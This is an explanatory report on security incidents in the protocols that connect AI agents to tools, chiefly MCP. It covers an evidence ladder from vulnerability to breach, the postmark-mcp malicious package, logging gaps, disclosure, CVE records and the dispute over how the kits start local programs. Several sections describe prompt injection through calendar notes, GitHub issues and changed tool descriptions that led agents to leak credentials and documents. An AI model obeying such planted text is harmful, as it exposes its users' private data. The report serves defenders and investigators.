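# Disclosure of security incidents in the protocols that connect AI agents to tools

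## How agents connect to tools, and what counts as a security incident

An AI agent is an application in which a language model calls other programs to look things up, change files, send messages or book appointments. Many agents reach those programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. The connection carries private documents, commands and often credentials, so a flaw or mistake in it can let strangers read or change things that belong to someone else. Disclosure means telling others about such a problem, whether in a researcher's private report to the firm that wrote the faulty program, a notice to a regulator, a letter to customers or an entry in a public catalogue. How much these reports can contain depends on who could see what happened, which depends on how the connection works.

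### One tool call, from request to result

In MCP, the host is the AI application that the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, and a server is a program that offers tools. The host creates a separate internal connector, called a client, for each server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*.

This section uses one invented example throughout. A small software company writes a calendar connector and publishes the code. The connector is an MCP server with tools to search, create and move appointments. A law firm runs the connector for its staff. One of its lawyers asks her AI assistant to move Thursday's meeting with an insurer to the following week.

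1. Before the lawyer typed anything, the client had sent the connector a `tools/list` request. The connector replied with the name of each tool, a description in plain English and the format of its inputs. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives them to the model.
2. From the lawyer's sentence and the tool descriptions, the model produces the name of a tool and the arguments for it: search, Thursday, "insurer".
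3. The host may show her this call and wait for approval. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a part of the current specification, a person "should" always be able to refuse a call. In the language of standards that is a recommendation; a requirement would read "must".
4. The client sends the connector a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the arguments.
5. The connector checks the request and queries the outside service, here the company that stores the law firm's calendars, with a credential issued for that purpose.
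6. The calendar company returns the appointment. The connector wraps it in a result, the client passes the result to the host, and the host adds the text to what the model has in front of it. The model then calls a second tool to move the meeting.

No participant sees all of this. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host, and that a server should not see all of it or see into other servers. So the connector can record a search for "insurer" but not the sentence that prompted it. The calendar company can record a query made with the connector's credential, but it usually cannot tell from that alone whether the query came from the lawyer, her assistant or a thief.

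The latest revision of the protocol changed where some of these traces appear. Earlier versions allowed a session identifier that linked a series of calls. The July 2026 version has no sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so each request is independent. This version also puts the tool's name in an HTTP header, where a gateway (a checkpoint that an organisation puts in front of its servers) can read it without opening the message.

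### What local and remote servers leave visible

A local server is a process that the host starts on the user's own computer. The host and server exchange messages through the server's standard input and output (stdio), so their messages don't cross a network. Outsiders can see the server's package on a public download site, with its code and version number, but they cannot reach or count the running servers. Any traces of what happened after installation are on the user's machine, and the user may know very little about it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that users have no insight into the commands that a compromised local server executes.

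A remote server answers over HTTP and typically serves many clients at once. Some remote servers sit behind a company firewall, where outsiders can see no more of them than of a local server. Others have a public address, and if one requires no login, anyone who finds it can send `tools/list` and receive a machine-readable inventory of what the server can do. In *Exposed by Design*, the security researcher Nicolás Padilla (2026) set out to measure this exposure, at a time when internet scans showed more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints. Login is optional in MCP. The protocol launched with no authorization rules, and the maintainers added a framework in March 2025 and have tightened it since. However, Dhamsania (2026) points out in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that servers from the first year probably still carry the old assumptions.

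An outsider can therefore establish that a calendar connector is open and which tools it offers. Finding out who else has called it requires the operator's logs, which may not exist. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reported in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data.

### The parties

Knowledge of an incident, and the job of announcing it, can fall to any of seven parties.

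| Party | In the example | What it may know | What others would look to it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the protocol and its software kits | The MCP project | Flaws common to many servers | Corrected kits and notices about them |
| Server author | The software company | Faults in its code, and researchers' reports of them | A fix and a list of affected versions |
| Host vendor | The maker of the AI assistant | The conversation, tool calls and approvals, if its product keeps them | Fixes to the application, warnings of misuse |
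| Registry | A catalogue that lists the connector | Publisher, version, status of the entry | Removal of malicious entries |
| Operator | The law firm | Server logs, accounts, whose data was within reach | Word to the people affected and, where the law requires it, to authorities |
| Outside service | The calendar company | Queries under the connector's credential | Warnings of suspicious access |
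| User | The lawyer | What she asked for, and what looks wrong | A report to the operator |

One party can hold several of these roles. For example, someone who installs a local server is both its user and its operator, and has no security department to contact.

The maintainers are no longer an Anthropic team. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the nonprofit Linux Foundation, in December 2025 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Two lead maintainers have the final say on technical matters, above six other core maintainers. Model Context Protocol reserves no seats for companies; people hold them as individuals. The project publishes a standard and the software kits that others use to build servers. It does not run those servers, so the maintainers would learn of a break-in at the law firm only if somebody told them. They do learn of flaws in the kits, which matter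 well beyond one firm because the main kits together are downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

The official Model Context Protocol registry, backed by Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft, stores descriptions of public servers. Its maintainers check that publishers own the names they publish under, but leave scanning server code to others. Under the protocol's *Moderation Policy*, they will not remove a server for having security vulnerabilities. When they remove one for another reason, its entry normally stays readable with the status "deleted", but does not describe any harm the server caused.

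Besides MCP, agents use Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google launched in April 2025. A2A lets agents find one another through published descriptions called agent cards and hand over tasks. It joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives both instructions and data as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection exploits this confusion. Suppose a stranger sends the lawyer a meeting invitation with text in the notes field addressed to her AI assistant. When she asks for a summary of her week, the connector returns the invitation along with her other appointments. The model may then act on the planted text, for instance by creating an invitation to the stranger that lists those appointments.

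Every message in that sequence is well formed and carries valid credentials. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a working draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, traces the problem to a server-side assumption that the arguments of a call come from an authorised host with vetted inputs, when they come from a model that outside text can steer. The connector's code did what its author intended, and its log shows an ordinary call by an authorised user.

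Tool descriptions are a second route of attack, because the model reads them before it calls any tool. The NSA describes an experiment in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool description caused the client to leak WhatsApp messages. The description was harmless at installation and changed after the server's second use, so an investigator who read only the text the user approved would find nothing wrong.

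### A ladder of evidence

People who write about MCP security often fail to distinguish between claims that need quite different proof. The NSA's list of "real-world" issues covers risks "identified and/or exploited", and it includes both the WhatsApp experiment and a bug in a developer tool. Neither entry names a victim. Six terms distinguish such cases, and all of them can apply in turn to the calendar connector.

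A *vulnerability* is a flaw that could let someone do what they are not authorised to do, whether or not anyone has. The connector accepts a calendar's identifier as an argument without checking whether the caller may open that calendar. The specification's guidance on tools warns against a similar mistake. According to that guidance, an identifier is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's rights on every call. Anyone who can read the code can confirm that the flaw exists.

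An *exposure* is a server or data left within reach of people who should not have access, without proof that anyone reached it. For example, the law firm puts the connector on a public address and forgets to switch on the login. A single request from outside is enough to confirm the exposure. This can happen even when the code has no faults, and a faulty connector on a closed network may never be exposed to strangers.

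In a *demonstration*, researchers carry out the attack without real victims to prove that it works. For example, a researcher installs the connector on her own machine, creates two test accounts and opens the second account's calendar from the first. The distinction is less clear when researchers test other people's servers. Padilla sent active probes to live servers; in one case he inferred a database flaw from a difference in response sizes, and he retained no data. An operator who found such requests in a log would have trouble telling them from the first steps of an intrusion. Whether such a probe counts as a demonstration depends on what permission the researcher had and what the server returned.

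*Exploitation* means somebody is using the flaw without permission. A security company runs decoy copies of the connector and records an unknown caller trying one calendar identifier after another. This is good evidence that attackers know about the flaw and use it, but it doesn't show that they have attacked a real system, since the only known target is a decoy.

An *incident* occurs when someone accesses, changes or reveals a particular victim's real systems or data without authority, whether by attack or by error. The law firm's log shows that an unknown caller moved eleven appointments. The tool for moving appointments returns only a confirmation, so as far as anyone can tell, nothing confidential left the firm.

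A *breach* is an incident in which protected data or credentials reach someone not entitled to them. Later in the log, the same caller runs searches, and the connector returns clients' names and the subjects of their meetings. If the firm had logged the calls but not the size or content of the responses, it would know it had an incident but not whether it had a breach.

An incident or breach does not always begin with a vulnerability. If an administrator at the law firm sets one permission wrongly and the trainees' assistants start to display the partners' private appointments, the firm has an incident and a breach with no attacker and no flaw in the code. If a malicious local server copies a user's files, the user has also suffered a breach, yet there may be no vulnerability in the protocol to catalogue. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the software kits do not defend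 either end of a stdio connection against the other, since a malicious server can already run any code once the user has started it.

The levels also differ in who can establish them. Anyone with the necessary skills can establish a vulnerability, an exposure or a demonstration. Establishing an incident or a breach usually requires records that only the operator, the outside service or the host vendor holds, unless the intruder publishes the stolen data.

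### Records, scores, advisories and embargoes

The standard vocabulary of disclosure grew up around vulnerabilities, and most of it stays on that lowest rung.

A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) record gives a flaw a unique number in a public international list. Authorised organisations issue the numbers, and GitHub issues them for the official MCP repositories. For example, CVE-2025-49596 concerns MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers under development. The program accepted unverified input, which let an attacker run code remotely, and version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. A CVE number identifies a product and a flaw but does not imply that the flaw harmed anyone.

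Many records carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score combines how easily an attacker can use the flaw with how much damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability could follow. An attacker with an ordinary account can easily use the calendar flaw over the network, without any help from the victim, to read and alter everything. The flaw's base score under CVSS version 3.1 is therefore 8.1, or "high". The score would be the same whether nobody ever used the flaw or someone used it to copy every calendar in the firm.

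An advisory is a notice in which a vendor or project describes a vulnerability, the affected versions and the remedy. The law firm would learn from the software company's advisory which version of the connector to replace. Its clients would need a statement from the law firm to learn whether their own appointments had leaked, because the advisory would not include that information.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or after an agreed period, called the embargo, so that users have a chance to repair their systems before attackers read about it. As a result, some people know about flaws before they appear in the public record. Padilla tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. When he published his results, 19 of the advisories were public and the other 49 were still under a 90-day embargo.

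## Discovering that a breach has happened

Padilla could keep advisories under embargo because he already knew about the flaws. But at first only the intruder knows about a breach, and perhaps nobody does if an administrator's mistake caused it. People can discover it through the operator's logs, a customer's complaint, an outside researcher, automated scanning of software packages, a decoy server or the attacker's publicity.

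### Routes of discovery

The best documented case of discovery through an operator's logs comes from CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* (2026). CYFIRMA, which sells threat intelligence, does not name the victim, a financial firm, so outsiders can't check the account. The firm's agents used a weather and market data server from a public registry. The server worked normally for several weeks before its publisher changed a tool description to direct the agent to read a cloud storage token and send it out inside what looked like a routine weather request. Other planted instructions made the agent search the firm's documents for financial reports and email them to an outside address. Fourteen days after the first access, an analyst reading application logs by hand noticed an AI assistant's account sending an unusual number of emails. No automatic alert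 had fired. CYFIRMA points out that this clue would not have existed if the documents had left through cloud storage.

An outside researcher discovered the Clawdbot exposure of January 2026. Clawdbot's gateway was a program that connected agents to several MCP servers and held the credentials for all of them. The researcher used Shodan, a search engine for machines on the internet, to find gateways that were open to anyone. CYFIRMA puts the number at more than 1,000. The gateway trusted every connection that appeared to come from its own machine, and operators had put it behind a proxy that made outside traffic appear local. On the ladder of evidence, this was an exposure. CYFIRMA also reports that criminals added the gateways to their target lists within days of publication and that the theft of credentials was "confirmed", but it does not say who confirmed it or which gateways the credentials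 came from.

Automated package scanning uncovered postmark-mcp, the case described below. There is no comparably clear example for the other routes to discovery. Neither postmark-mcp nor any of CYFIRMA's four case studies began with a customer's complaint, a decoy or an attacker's announcement, but these cases are too few to show that such discoveries never happen. CYFIRMA reports that intruders who connected to open Clawdbot gateways ignored the AI and sent commands straight to the control interface. A decoy gateway would yield this kind of observation, but CYFIRMA does not give its source.

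Complaints are also probably rare, because a customer has to notice an effect, such as an invitation from a stranger, and connect it to somebody's AI assistant. Copying a document leaves the original in place, so there may be nothing to notice. An intruder who wants to keep copying mail also has good reason not to publicize the breach.

### The postmark-mcp case

Companies use Postmark to email password resets, receipts and newsletters. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, a Postmark employee had written an MCP server for the service, and the company kept the code on GitHub. On 15 September 2025, another developer's account published a copy under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, the public download site for JavaScript packages. The copied files still listed the Postmark employee as the author.

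The copy worked and offered the same four tools as the original. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) lists them: send an email, send one from a template, list the templates and fetch delivery statistics. New versions followed quickly, and version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that put an outside address in the blind-copy (BCC) field of outgoing mail.

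The security company Koi sells software that checks packages before a client's developers install them. Its scanner flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed, and its researchers then read the code and found the line. By Koi's account, the discovery did not involve a report from a victim. Koi published its findings on 25 September. It says the scanner caught the change as soon as it appeared but gives no date for this, so it is unclear how long the company knew before it warned the public.

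The package sent a hidden copy of ordinary emails but not of messages sent from a template. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) prints version 1.0.18 in full, and the line that adds the copy appears only in the tool for ordinary emails. Koi wrote that the package copied "every email", and most of the press repeated this. None of the package's tools read mail, so it could not open anyone's inbox, although Infosecurity Magazine's article suggests it could.

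The dates also need correcting. By Snyk's timeline, the first version of the package appeared on 15 September and the last on 17 September, and the package was gone from npm by 25 September. The fifteen harmless versions that supposedly built up trust therefore took two days, whereas Koi's report describes tools that stay legitimate for months before they turn malicious. The malicious code was available on npm for about eight days, though Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* describes the backdoor as forwarding mail "for months". The code ran for longer on some machines, because deleting a package from npm does not remove installed copies.

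The package's author did not reply to Koi or Infosecurity Magazine, and he deleted the package after Koi contacted him. Koi told the magazine that it had saved the evidence by then. The real Postmark said that it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package", that it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, and that its own services remained secure. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email.

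The email logs were the right place to look because no record nearer to the user showed the leak. The malicious server wrote the recipient and subject of each ordinary email to its own log before sending it, and a message number afterwards. The assistant received the same three facts in the reply. A careful user who approved each call would have seen the correct recipient, subject and text, because the server added the hidden address after it received the approved arguments. The version number didn't help either, because the code of 1.0.18 reported its version to clients as 1.0.0.

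That left Postmark's records of what it had delivered. Postmark's *How long are Inbound and Outbound messages stored in activity?* gives a default retention period of 45 days for message content and metadata, which customers can set from 7 to 365 days. On the default setting, the records for 17 September would have expired around 1 November, so a company that heard of the case in December could no longer have checked its September mail there.

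Nobody could establish how many messages reached the outside address, what the recipient did with them or why. Koi guessed the number of affected organisations from downloads. No published account names a victim or includes a copied email. The public evidence therefore proves only that malicious code was available and that people downloaded it. Those two facts make a breach very likely, but only Postmark's customers could confirm it.

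### Why a leak through prompt injection looks like authorised use

The postmark-mcp server's code was malicious, so a scanner could find it. A prompt injection can happen even when the code has no flaws, as in the earlier example of the stranger who sent the lawyer an invitation with text planted in its notes field.

1. The calendar company stores the invitation. Law firms receive invitations from outsiders every day, so there is nothing to flag.
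2. The lawyer asks for a summary of her week. This is a genuine request from a genuine user.
3. The client calls the search tool. The connector checks her credential, finds it valid and logs a successful search.
4. The result brings the planted text into the model's input. A log that keeps only the tool's name and the outcome does not contain this text.
5. The model acts on the text and calls the tool for creating appointments, with the stranger as a guest and the week's appointments in the notes. The client sends this call with the same valid credential.
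6. If the host asks for approval and the lawyer clicks "allow" without reading closely, the log gains a record of her consent.
7. The calendar company sends the invitation to the stranger, as it would for any other guest.

At every step the software confirms that the account is allowed to perform the action, but it never checks whether the lawyer wanted it.

CYFIRMA makes the same point about a demonstration that the security firm Invariant Labs published in May 2025. The researchers planted instructions in a GitHub issue, which is a public problem report, and an agent that read the issue sent out material from private repositories. The GitHub server's tool descriptions contained no malicious instructions, and each operation in its logs was normal on its own. To detect the leak, a defender would have had to recognise the outside destination or notice that the agent had read private content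 and immediately sent data out.

### What a log must record

To reconstruct such a case, an investigator needs several pieces of information, and different parties hold them.

| Piece | What it settles | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Whether anyone asked for the action | Host only |
| Tool description as the model saw it | Whether the server planted instructions | Host, if it saved the text; the server may since have changed it |
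| Arguments | What the agent tried to do, and what it sent | Host and server |
| Result | What came back, including any planted text | Host and server; the outside service knows what it actually did |
| Identity | Which person and which application were behind the call | Host; the server knows only the account it was shown |
| Token (its number, never the secret itself) | Which permission the caller used, and whether someone else could have used it | The service that issued it, and the server |

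The tool description is easy to lose. An investigator who asks the server for its tool list a month later gets the current list. The current specification also allows the list to vary with the caller's permissions, so the administrator may not see what the lawyer's assistant saw. CYFIRMA recommends comparing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the description each time the client fetches the list. This shows whether the description has changed, but an investigator also needs the old text to know what the model read.

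AuthZed, which sells authorization software, warns that a service token shared by many people doesn't show who made a call, and that gateways miss local servers. A gateway that reads only the HTTP headers also misses most of the arguments passed to tools. A server's author can choose arguments to be copied into the headers, but the Model Context Protocol guidance is not to do this with passwords, tokens or personal data.

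Investigators must also be able to match the records to one another. Tyk's *How to audit Model Context Protocol (MCP) server access and activity logs*, published by a gateway vendor, describes the usual difficulty, which is that client and server keep separate logs with nothing to connect them. The protocol's request numbers are unreliable for this purpose because the client repeats a call under a new number when a tool needs more input or after a connection breaks. A trace identifier, a single code that every program passes along and logs, solves this. Archestra's *What a real MCP audit trail for tool calls looks like*, also from a vendor, gives a sample record that combines such an identifier with the user, the client application and the token's owner.

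Here is the leak from the lawyer's calendar as a sparse log would show it:

```
09:14:07  search_events  ok
09:14:11  create_event   ok
```

An investigator learns that an assistant searched a calendar and made an appointment, which is what calendar assistants do all day. With the missing fields, joined from the host's and the connector's logs, the same four seconds look like this:

```
09:14:07  search_events  ok      trace 7c1e
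  identity     lawyer-12, desktop assistant
  token        no. 58f2, owner lawyer-12
  request      "Summarise my week"
  description  unchanged since installation (text saved)
  arguments    9 to 13 November
  result       14 appointments; no. 9 came from an outside
               address and has a long note (text saved)

09:14:11  create_event   ok      trace 7c1e
  identity     lawyer-12, desktop assistant
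  token        no. 58f2, owner lawyer-12
  request      "Summarise my week"
  description  unchanged since installation (text saved)
  arguments    guest: sender of no. 9
               notes: titles of the other 13 appointments
  result       created, invitation sent
```

A request for a summary is no reason to invite anyone. The guest is the sender of appointment 9, and the saved note contains the instructions. The firm now knows that it had a breach and which 13 titles were sent outside the firm. It also knows that the connector's author did not alter the tool descriptions, and that a stolen token is unlikely because the call came through the lawyer's own assistant.

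Even this record would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because the request, description, arguments and result were all normal. Only the outside service's record of the delivered message contained the extra recipient. The fuller log also needs its own protection, because it is a second copy of the firm's confidential appointments.

### What the protocol and products log by default

The current specification does not require anyone to keep such a record. It states that clients "should" log tool use for audit purposes, but prescribes no format. It also recommends, but does not require, that clients identify themselves on each request. The July 2026 revision added a convention for passing trace identifiers between programs (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), which gives operators a standard way to link their logs.

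MCP has a logging feature, but it is meant for sending status and error messages to the client while the server handles a request. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) says that the server must not send these messages unless the client asks for them with that request, and that the client may choose whether to save them. The messages must not contain credentials or personal identifying information, so they could not name the lawyer. This rule does not apply to an operator's private audit log. The same revision of the protocol deprecated the feature, which will remain for at least twelve months. Developers of local servers should now write to the program's standard error output, and others can use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting operational data. A page for users of the official Python kit, also called Model Context Protocol's *Logging*, says that the revision "does not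 replace" the feature and directs developers to Python's standard logging library.

Each server's author therefore decides what it records. Bishop Fox, which sells security testing, reports that most servers log nothing or only a tool name and a timestamp, as in the two-line example. The NSA also found that logs were absent or minimal, though Bishop Fox has an interest in making the gap look large. Host vendors also decide what to record, so an operator has to check before an incident which records its AI application keeps and for how long.

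According to Dumbris (2026), in *The Official MCP 2026 Roadmap Names the Enterprise Gaps*, the maintainers' roadmap for MCP lists audit trails among the needs of large organisations but leaves them to optional extensions and a working group. If that remains the plan, a server could comply fully with the core protocol and still keep no usable audit trail.

### How long breaches go unnoticed

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first successful access and its discovery. There is very little published evidence on dwell time for MCP from 2025 and 2026. CYFIRMA's summary mentions confirmed intrusions with dwell times of "fourteen days or more", but its report describes only one in detail, the intrusion at the financial firm. CYFIRMA sells services to companies worried about such intrusions, and no one else has published on the case. An incident at the web host Mittwald went undetected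 for eight days.

The eight-day figure for postmark-mcp measures the time from the release of the malicious version to the public warning, whereas dwell time varies by user. A user who installed it on 24 September and read the news the next day had a dwell time of one day, while someone who never heard of the case may still be sending copies of their emails. Koi could date the change because npm keeps a public version history, but a poisoned calendar invitation leaves no such public trace.

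These figures are too few and too varied to average, and they cover only breaches that somebody eventually noticed. The dwell time of an undiscovered breach can't be measured yet, and may never be if the logs expire before anyone looks. The typical dwell time is therefore probably longer than the published cases suggest, but those cases give no basis for estimating how much longer.

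## Reporting a vulnerability, and how vendors respond

Operators usually depend on someone else to find a flaw before an intruder does and report it to the people who can fix it. For example, a researcher reading the calendar connector's published code might notice that it opens any calendar whose identifier the caller supplies. She would usually confirm the flaw, find out who is responsible for it, report it privately, agree on an embargo, wait for the fix, get a CVE record and publish, but any of these steps can go wrong.

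### Confirming the flaw

The connector's code is public, so the researcher can demonstrate the flaw on her own copy with two test accounts, without touching anybody's data. She notes the version and settings because the software company will need them to repeat the test.

A hosted service is harder to test because nobody outside the provider has a copy. A researcher can test the live service using two accounts of her own and stop at the first sign of the flaw, or she can ask the provider for permission and risk a refusal. Stopping early lowers the risk of reaching other customers' data, but it may leave her with too little evidence to convince the provider.

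In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that its researchers had run commands on six live platforms and got a malicious test server into nine of eleven MCP registries. Running a command on a production server is very convincing proof of a vulnerability, but many countries punish unauthorised access whatever the motive. Researchers who can install the same software themselves have little reason to take that risk.

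### Finding who owns it

The flaw may be in the protocol, a software kit, the server or the host (the AI application). Building a bare server with the same kit can help locate it. If the bare server has the flaw too, the fault is probably in the kit, or in the protocol if the specification requires that behaviour. If the flaw depends on what the host shows its user or lets through, the host vendor is responsible. The calendar flaw is easy to place because only the connector's own code fails to check who may open which calendar.

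Responsibility is harder to assign in cases where the specification only recommends a check. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) reports that only about 21.5% of the specification's clauses are absolute requirements, and the rest are conditional, recommended or optional. A software development kit can therefore leave out a recommended check and still comply. Its maintainers can then say that the check wasn't required, while the specification's maintainers can say that they recommended it.

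Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) security policy, maintainers who receive a report about one official SDK check whether the others share the flaw. If the cause is in the specification, they raise it with the specification's maintainers. A Security Interest Group directs questions that don't fit a single repository. The project does not accept vulnerability reports for its reference servers, which it describes as educational examples. This exclusion is a weakness because developers copy examples.

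### The private report and the embargo

The specification and every official kit have a private reporting form on GitHub, and the project asks people not to report vulnerabilities in public issues or discussions. For an independent server like the calendar connector, the researcher has to look for a similar form, a security address or a bounty programme. If she finds none, she can ask the author for a private channel without describing the flaw. Many people open a public issue instead, which lets attackers read about the flaw as soon as the author can.

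The vendor may also say nothing. OX Security reported a flaw in Langflow, an IBM-owned program for building AI agents, on 11 January 2026. It says it tried repeatedly to reach the maintainers and got its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March, 66 days later. Under a 90-day embargo, that would have left 24 days for the whole repair.

An embargo can have a fixed end, like the 90 days Padilla used, or last until the fix is ready. A fixed date puts pressure on a slow vendor, but it can arrive before a difficult repair is finished. The researcher must then either publish a flaw that users can't fix or leave them unaware of it for longer. When a flaw affects several kits, the maintainers try to release all the fixes and advisories together, because the first advisory would show attackers where to look in the other kits. The embargo then has to last until the slowest kit is fixed, and more people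 have to keep the secret. In open-source projects, the fix itself is public, so an attacker who reads code changes may work out the flaw before the advisory appears.

### The fix, and how long it takes

The best figures on repairs come from Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. The Tongji University team searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" in February 2026 and found 116 CVE records, 35 of which concerned open-source MCP servers. They found 18 more valid reports among the public issues in the GitHub repositories of 100 popular servers, bringing the total to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. In 27 of these vulnerabilities, text from an outsider could be run as an operating system command.

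| Maintainers' response | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority mitigation | 33 | 62.3% |
| Low-priority mitigation | 8 | 15.1% |
| A response but no mitigation | 9 | 17.0% |
| No response | 3 | 5.7% |

Fixes took 37.3 days on average. The unpatched flaws had been open for an average of 92.3 days when the data collection ended.

Both averages count from the first public report, so a company that spends 80 days of an embargo on a repair and then publishes the fix and the advisory together would count as taking close to zero days. The 37.3-day average therefore measures how long users were without a fix after attackers could have read about the flaw, which is arguably more useful to know than how fast vendors act on a private report. The 92.3-day average can only grow, because those flaws were still open. Both averages cover small groups, so a few very slow projects could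 account for much of them.

Shi and colleagues call the response "generally slow and inadequate", which seems harsh given that 41 of 53 flaws received some mitigation and only three reports got no reply. However, part of the sample comes from the most popular servers on GitHub, and the rest was already in a public database. The response is probably worse for obscure servers with one part-time author.

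Repairs were also surprisingly large, averaging about 204 changed lines across three files, and four of the 41 didn't work. Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text, shows how a repair can fall short. It would fetch any address it was given, including private pages on its own network. A contributor added a filter for private addresses, but a user then commented that the filter could be bypassed in the same ways as in the project it came from. The researcher in the calendar example should therefore test the fix before the embargo ends, while she can still report a bypass in private.

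For operators whose vendor never fixes the flaw, the same team proposes adding security warnings to the tool descriptions and making the model reconsider each call as a stopgap. In their tests with GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from 56.6% to 0.04%. However, the flaw remains in the server, and anyone who can call the server without going through the model can still exploit it.

### Who assigns CVE numbers

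CVE Numbering Authorities issue CVE numbers, each for a declared range of products. Under the CVE Program's rules, the authority whose range fits best gets the first opportunity to assign a number. This is normally the vendor, if the vendor is an authority. GitHub's range includes the official MCP repositories and many other open-source projects. If there is no more suitable authority, a researcher can apply to MITRE, the US nonprofit that acts as the last resort for most software. The authority decides whether a report describes a vulnerability, so a vendor that is its own authority judges reports about its own products, although the finder can dispute the decision.

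Hosted services can have CVE records too. Under the CVE rules, an authority may not refuse a number just because the flaw is in a cloud service or an AI product, and a special tag marks records about software that exists only as a hosted service. The rules recommend, but do not require, a number when a flaw could do significant harm or when people other than the vendor need to act. If the software company hosted the calendar connector itself, it could fix the flaw for everybody at once, and the law firm would have nothing to install. The company might then see no reason to publish, even though the law firm would want to check whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

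A CVE number can exist long before its official record contains anything useful. One of OX's findings concerned LiteLLM, a program that gives applications access to many AI models through a single gateway. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), MITRE reserved the number on 4 March 2026 and published the record on 15 July. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same publication date in its own *CVE-2026-30623* (2026). OX disclosed the flaw publicly on 15 April, so the number was publicly known for three months while its official record was empty.

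The published record is also of little use to automatic scanners. The description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* names LiteLLM, but the vendor, product and version fields all contain "n/a". A scanner that compares those fields with a list of installed software would find no match.

The severity score is doubtful as well. Intruder, a security company, shows a scoring string for this record that gives 9.8 on the assumption that an attacker needs no login. But OX's own table describes the attack as "authenticated", and LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), state in *Security Update* that an attacker needed a valid key. The same formula gives 8.8 if an ordinary login is required.

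GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), dated 25 April, describes a second flaw in LiteLLM, in which two functions for testing a server before saving it ran any command they received. A post that Intruder quotes says that both flaws had the same root cause and the same April fix, and that in June CVE-2026-42271 entered KEV, the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in LiteLLM* also reports exploitation. Attackers were therefore using this second flaw before the official record of the first had any content.

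The last step is the advisory. The calendar connector's advisory should list the affected and fixed versions, any settings the law firm must change, and the log entries that would suggest an intruder had already used the flaw. Vendors often omit the log entries, which would prompt customers to look for an incident as well as fix the vulnerability.

### The dispute over how the kits start local programs

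All this assumes that the vendor agrees there is a flaw. In OX's best-known case, Anthropic did not.

When a host starts a local server, it gives the software kit a command to run. The kit runs the command and then tries to communicate with the new process over MCP. If the process is not an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but the command has already run. This does no harm when the application's developer chooses the command. OX found applications that let users, and sometimes strangers, enter it. Those strangers could then take control of the machine. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* recounts how the researchers first noticed this behaviour in an agent called GPT Researcher. They suspected an adapter from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, and finally traced the behaviour to MCP's own code.

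OX argues that this is a vulnerability in MCP, because the official kits in every language behave the same way and give developers no warning. It proposed four changes:

- the kits would run only commands set out in advance in a manifest,
- they would block high-risk programs by default,
- a developer who wanted to accept commands from elsewhere would have to switch on a mode labelled as dangerous,
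- registries would require signed security information from verified developers.

OX had to make more than 30 separate disclosures, whereas a change in the kits would reach every product built on them. "Developers are not security engineers", OX's researchers wrote. OX estimated that up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable.

Anthropic's answer is known mainly through OX. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the maker of a competing security product, quotes Anthropic as saying that the design "does represent a secure default". Anthropic holds that this part of MCP is meant to start programs, and that developers must check any input they pass to it. In another statement, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said it did not consider the behaviour a valid vulnerability because the user can approve or refuse the change to a settings file.

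Several other vendors took the same position. LangChain said that application authors had to validate their inputs. FastMCP, which makes a popular toolkit for MCP servers, said that the transport starts a process "by design", and the code editor Cursor cited the user's click. Google acknowledged a "known issue" in its Gemini command-line agent but planned no fix in the near term.

The argument that users approve the command works only for code editors, where a person sees a proposed change. On an open Langflow installation, a stranger could send the command without logging in or getting anyone's approval. Even in an editor, approval may not mean much. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* points out that the window doesn't show that accepting the change will run a program. In the Windsurf editor, OX got a command to run without any approval after the user pasted in a prompt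 from a malicious website.

Anthropic also argues, more convincingly, that most programming languages have a function that starts another program, and that an application that lets strangers choose the program has a flaw of its own. Smimite, who audited his company's MCP server after reading OX's report, writes in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the headline suggests more than the technical finding shows.

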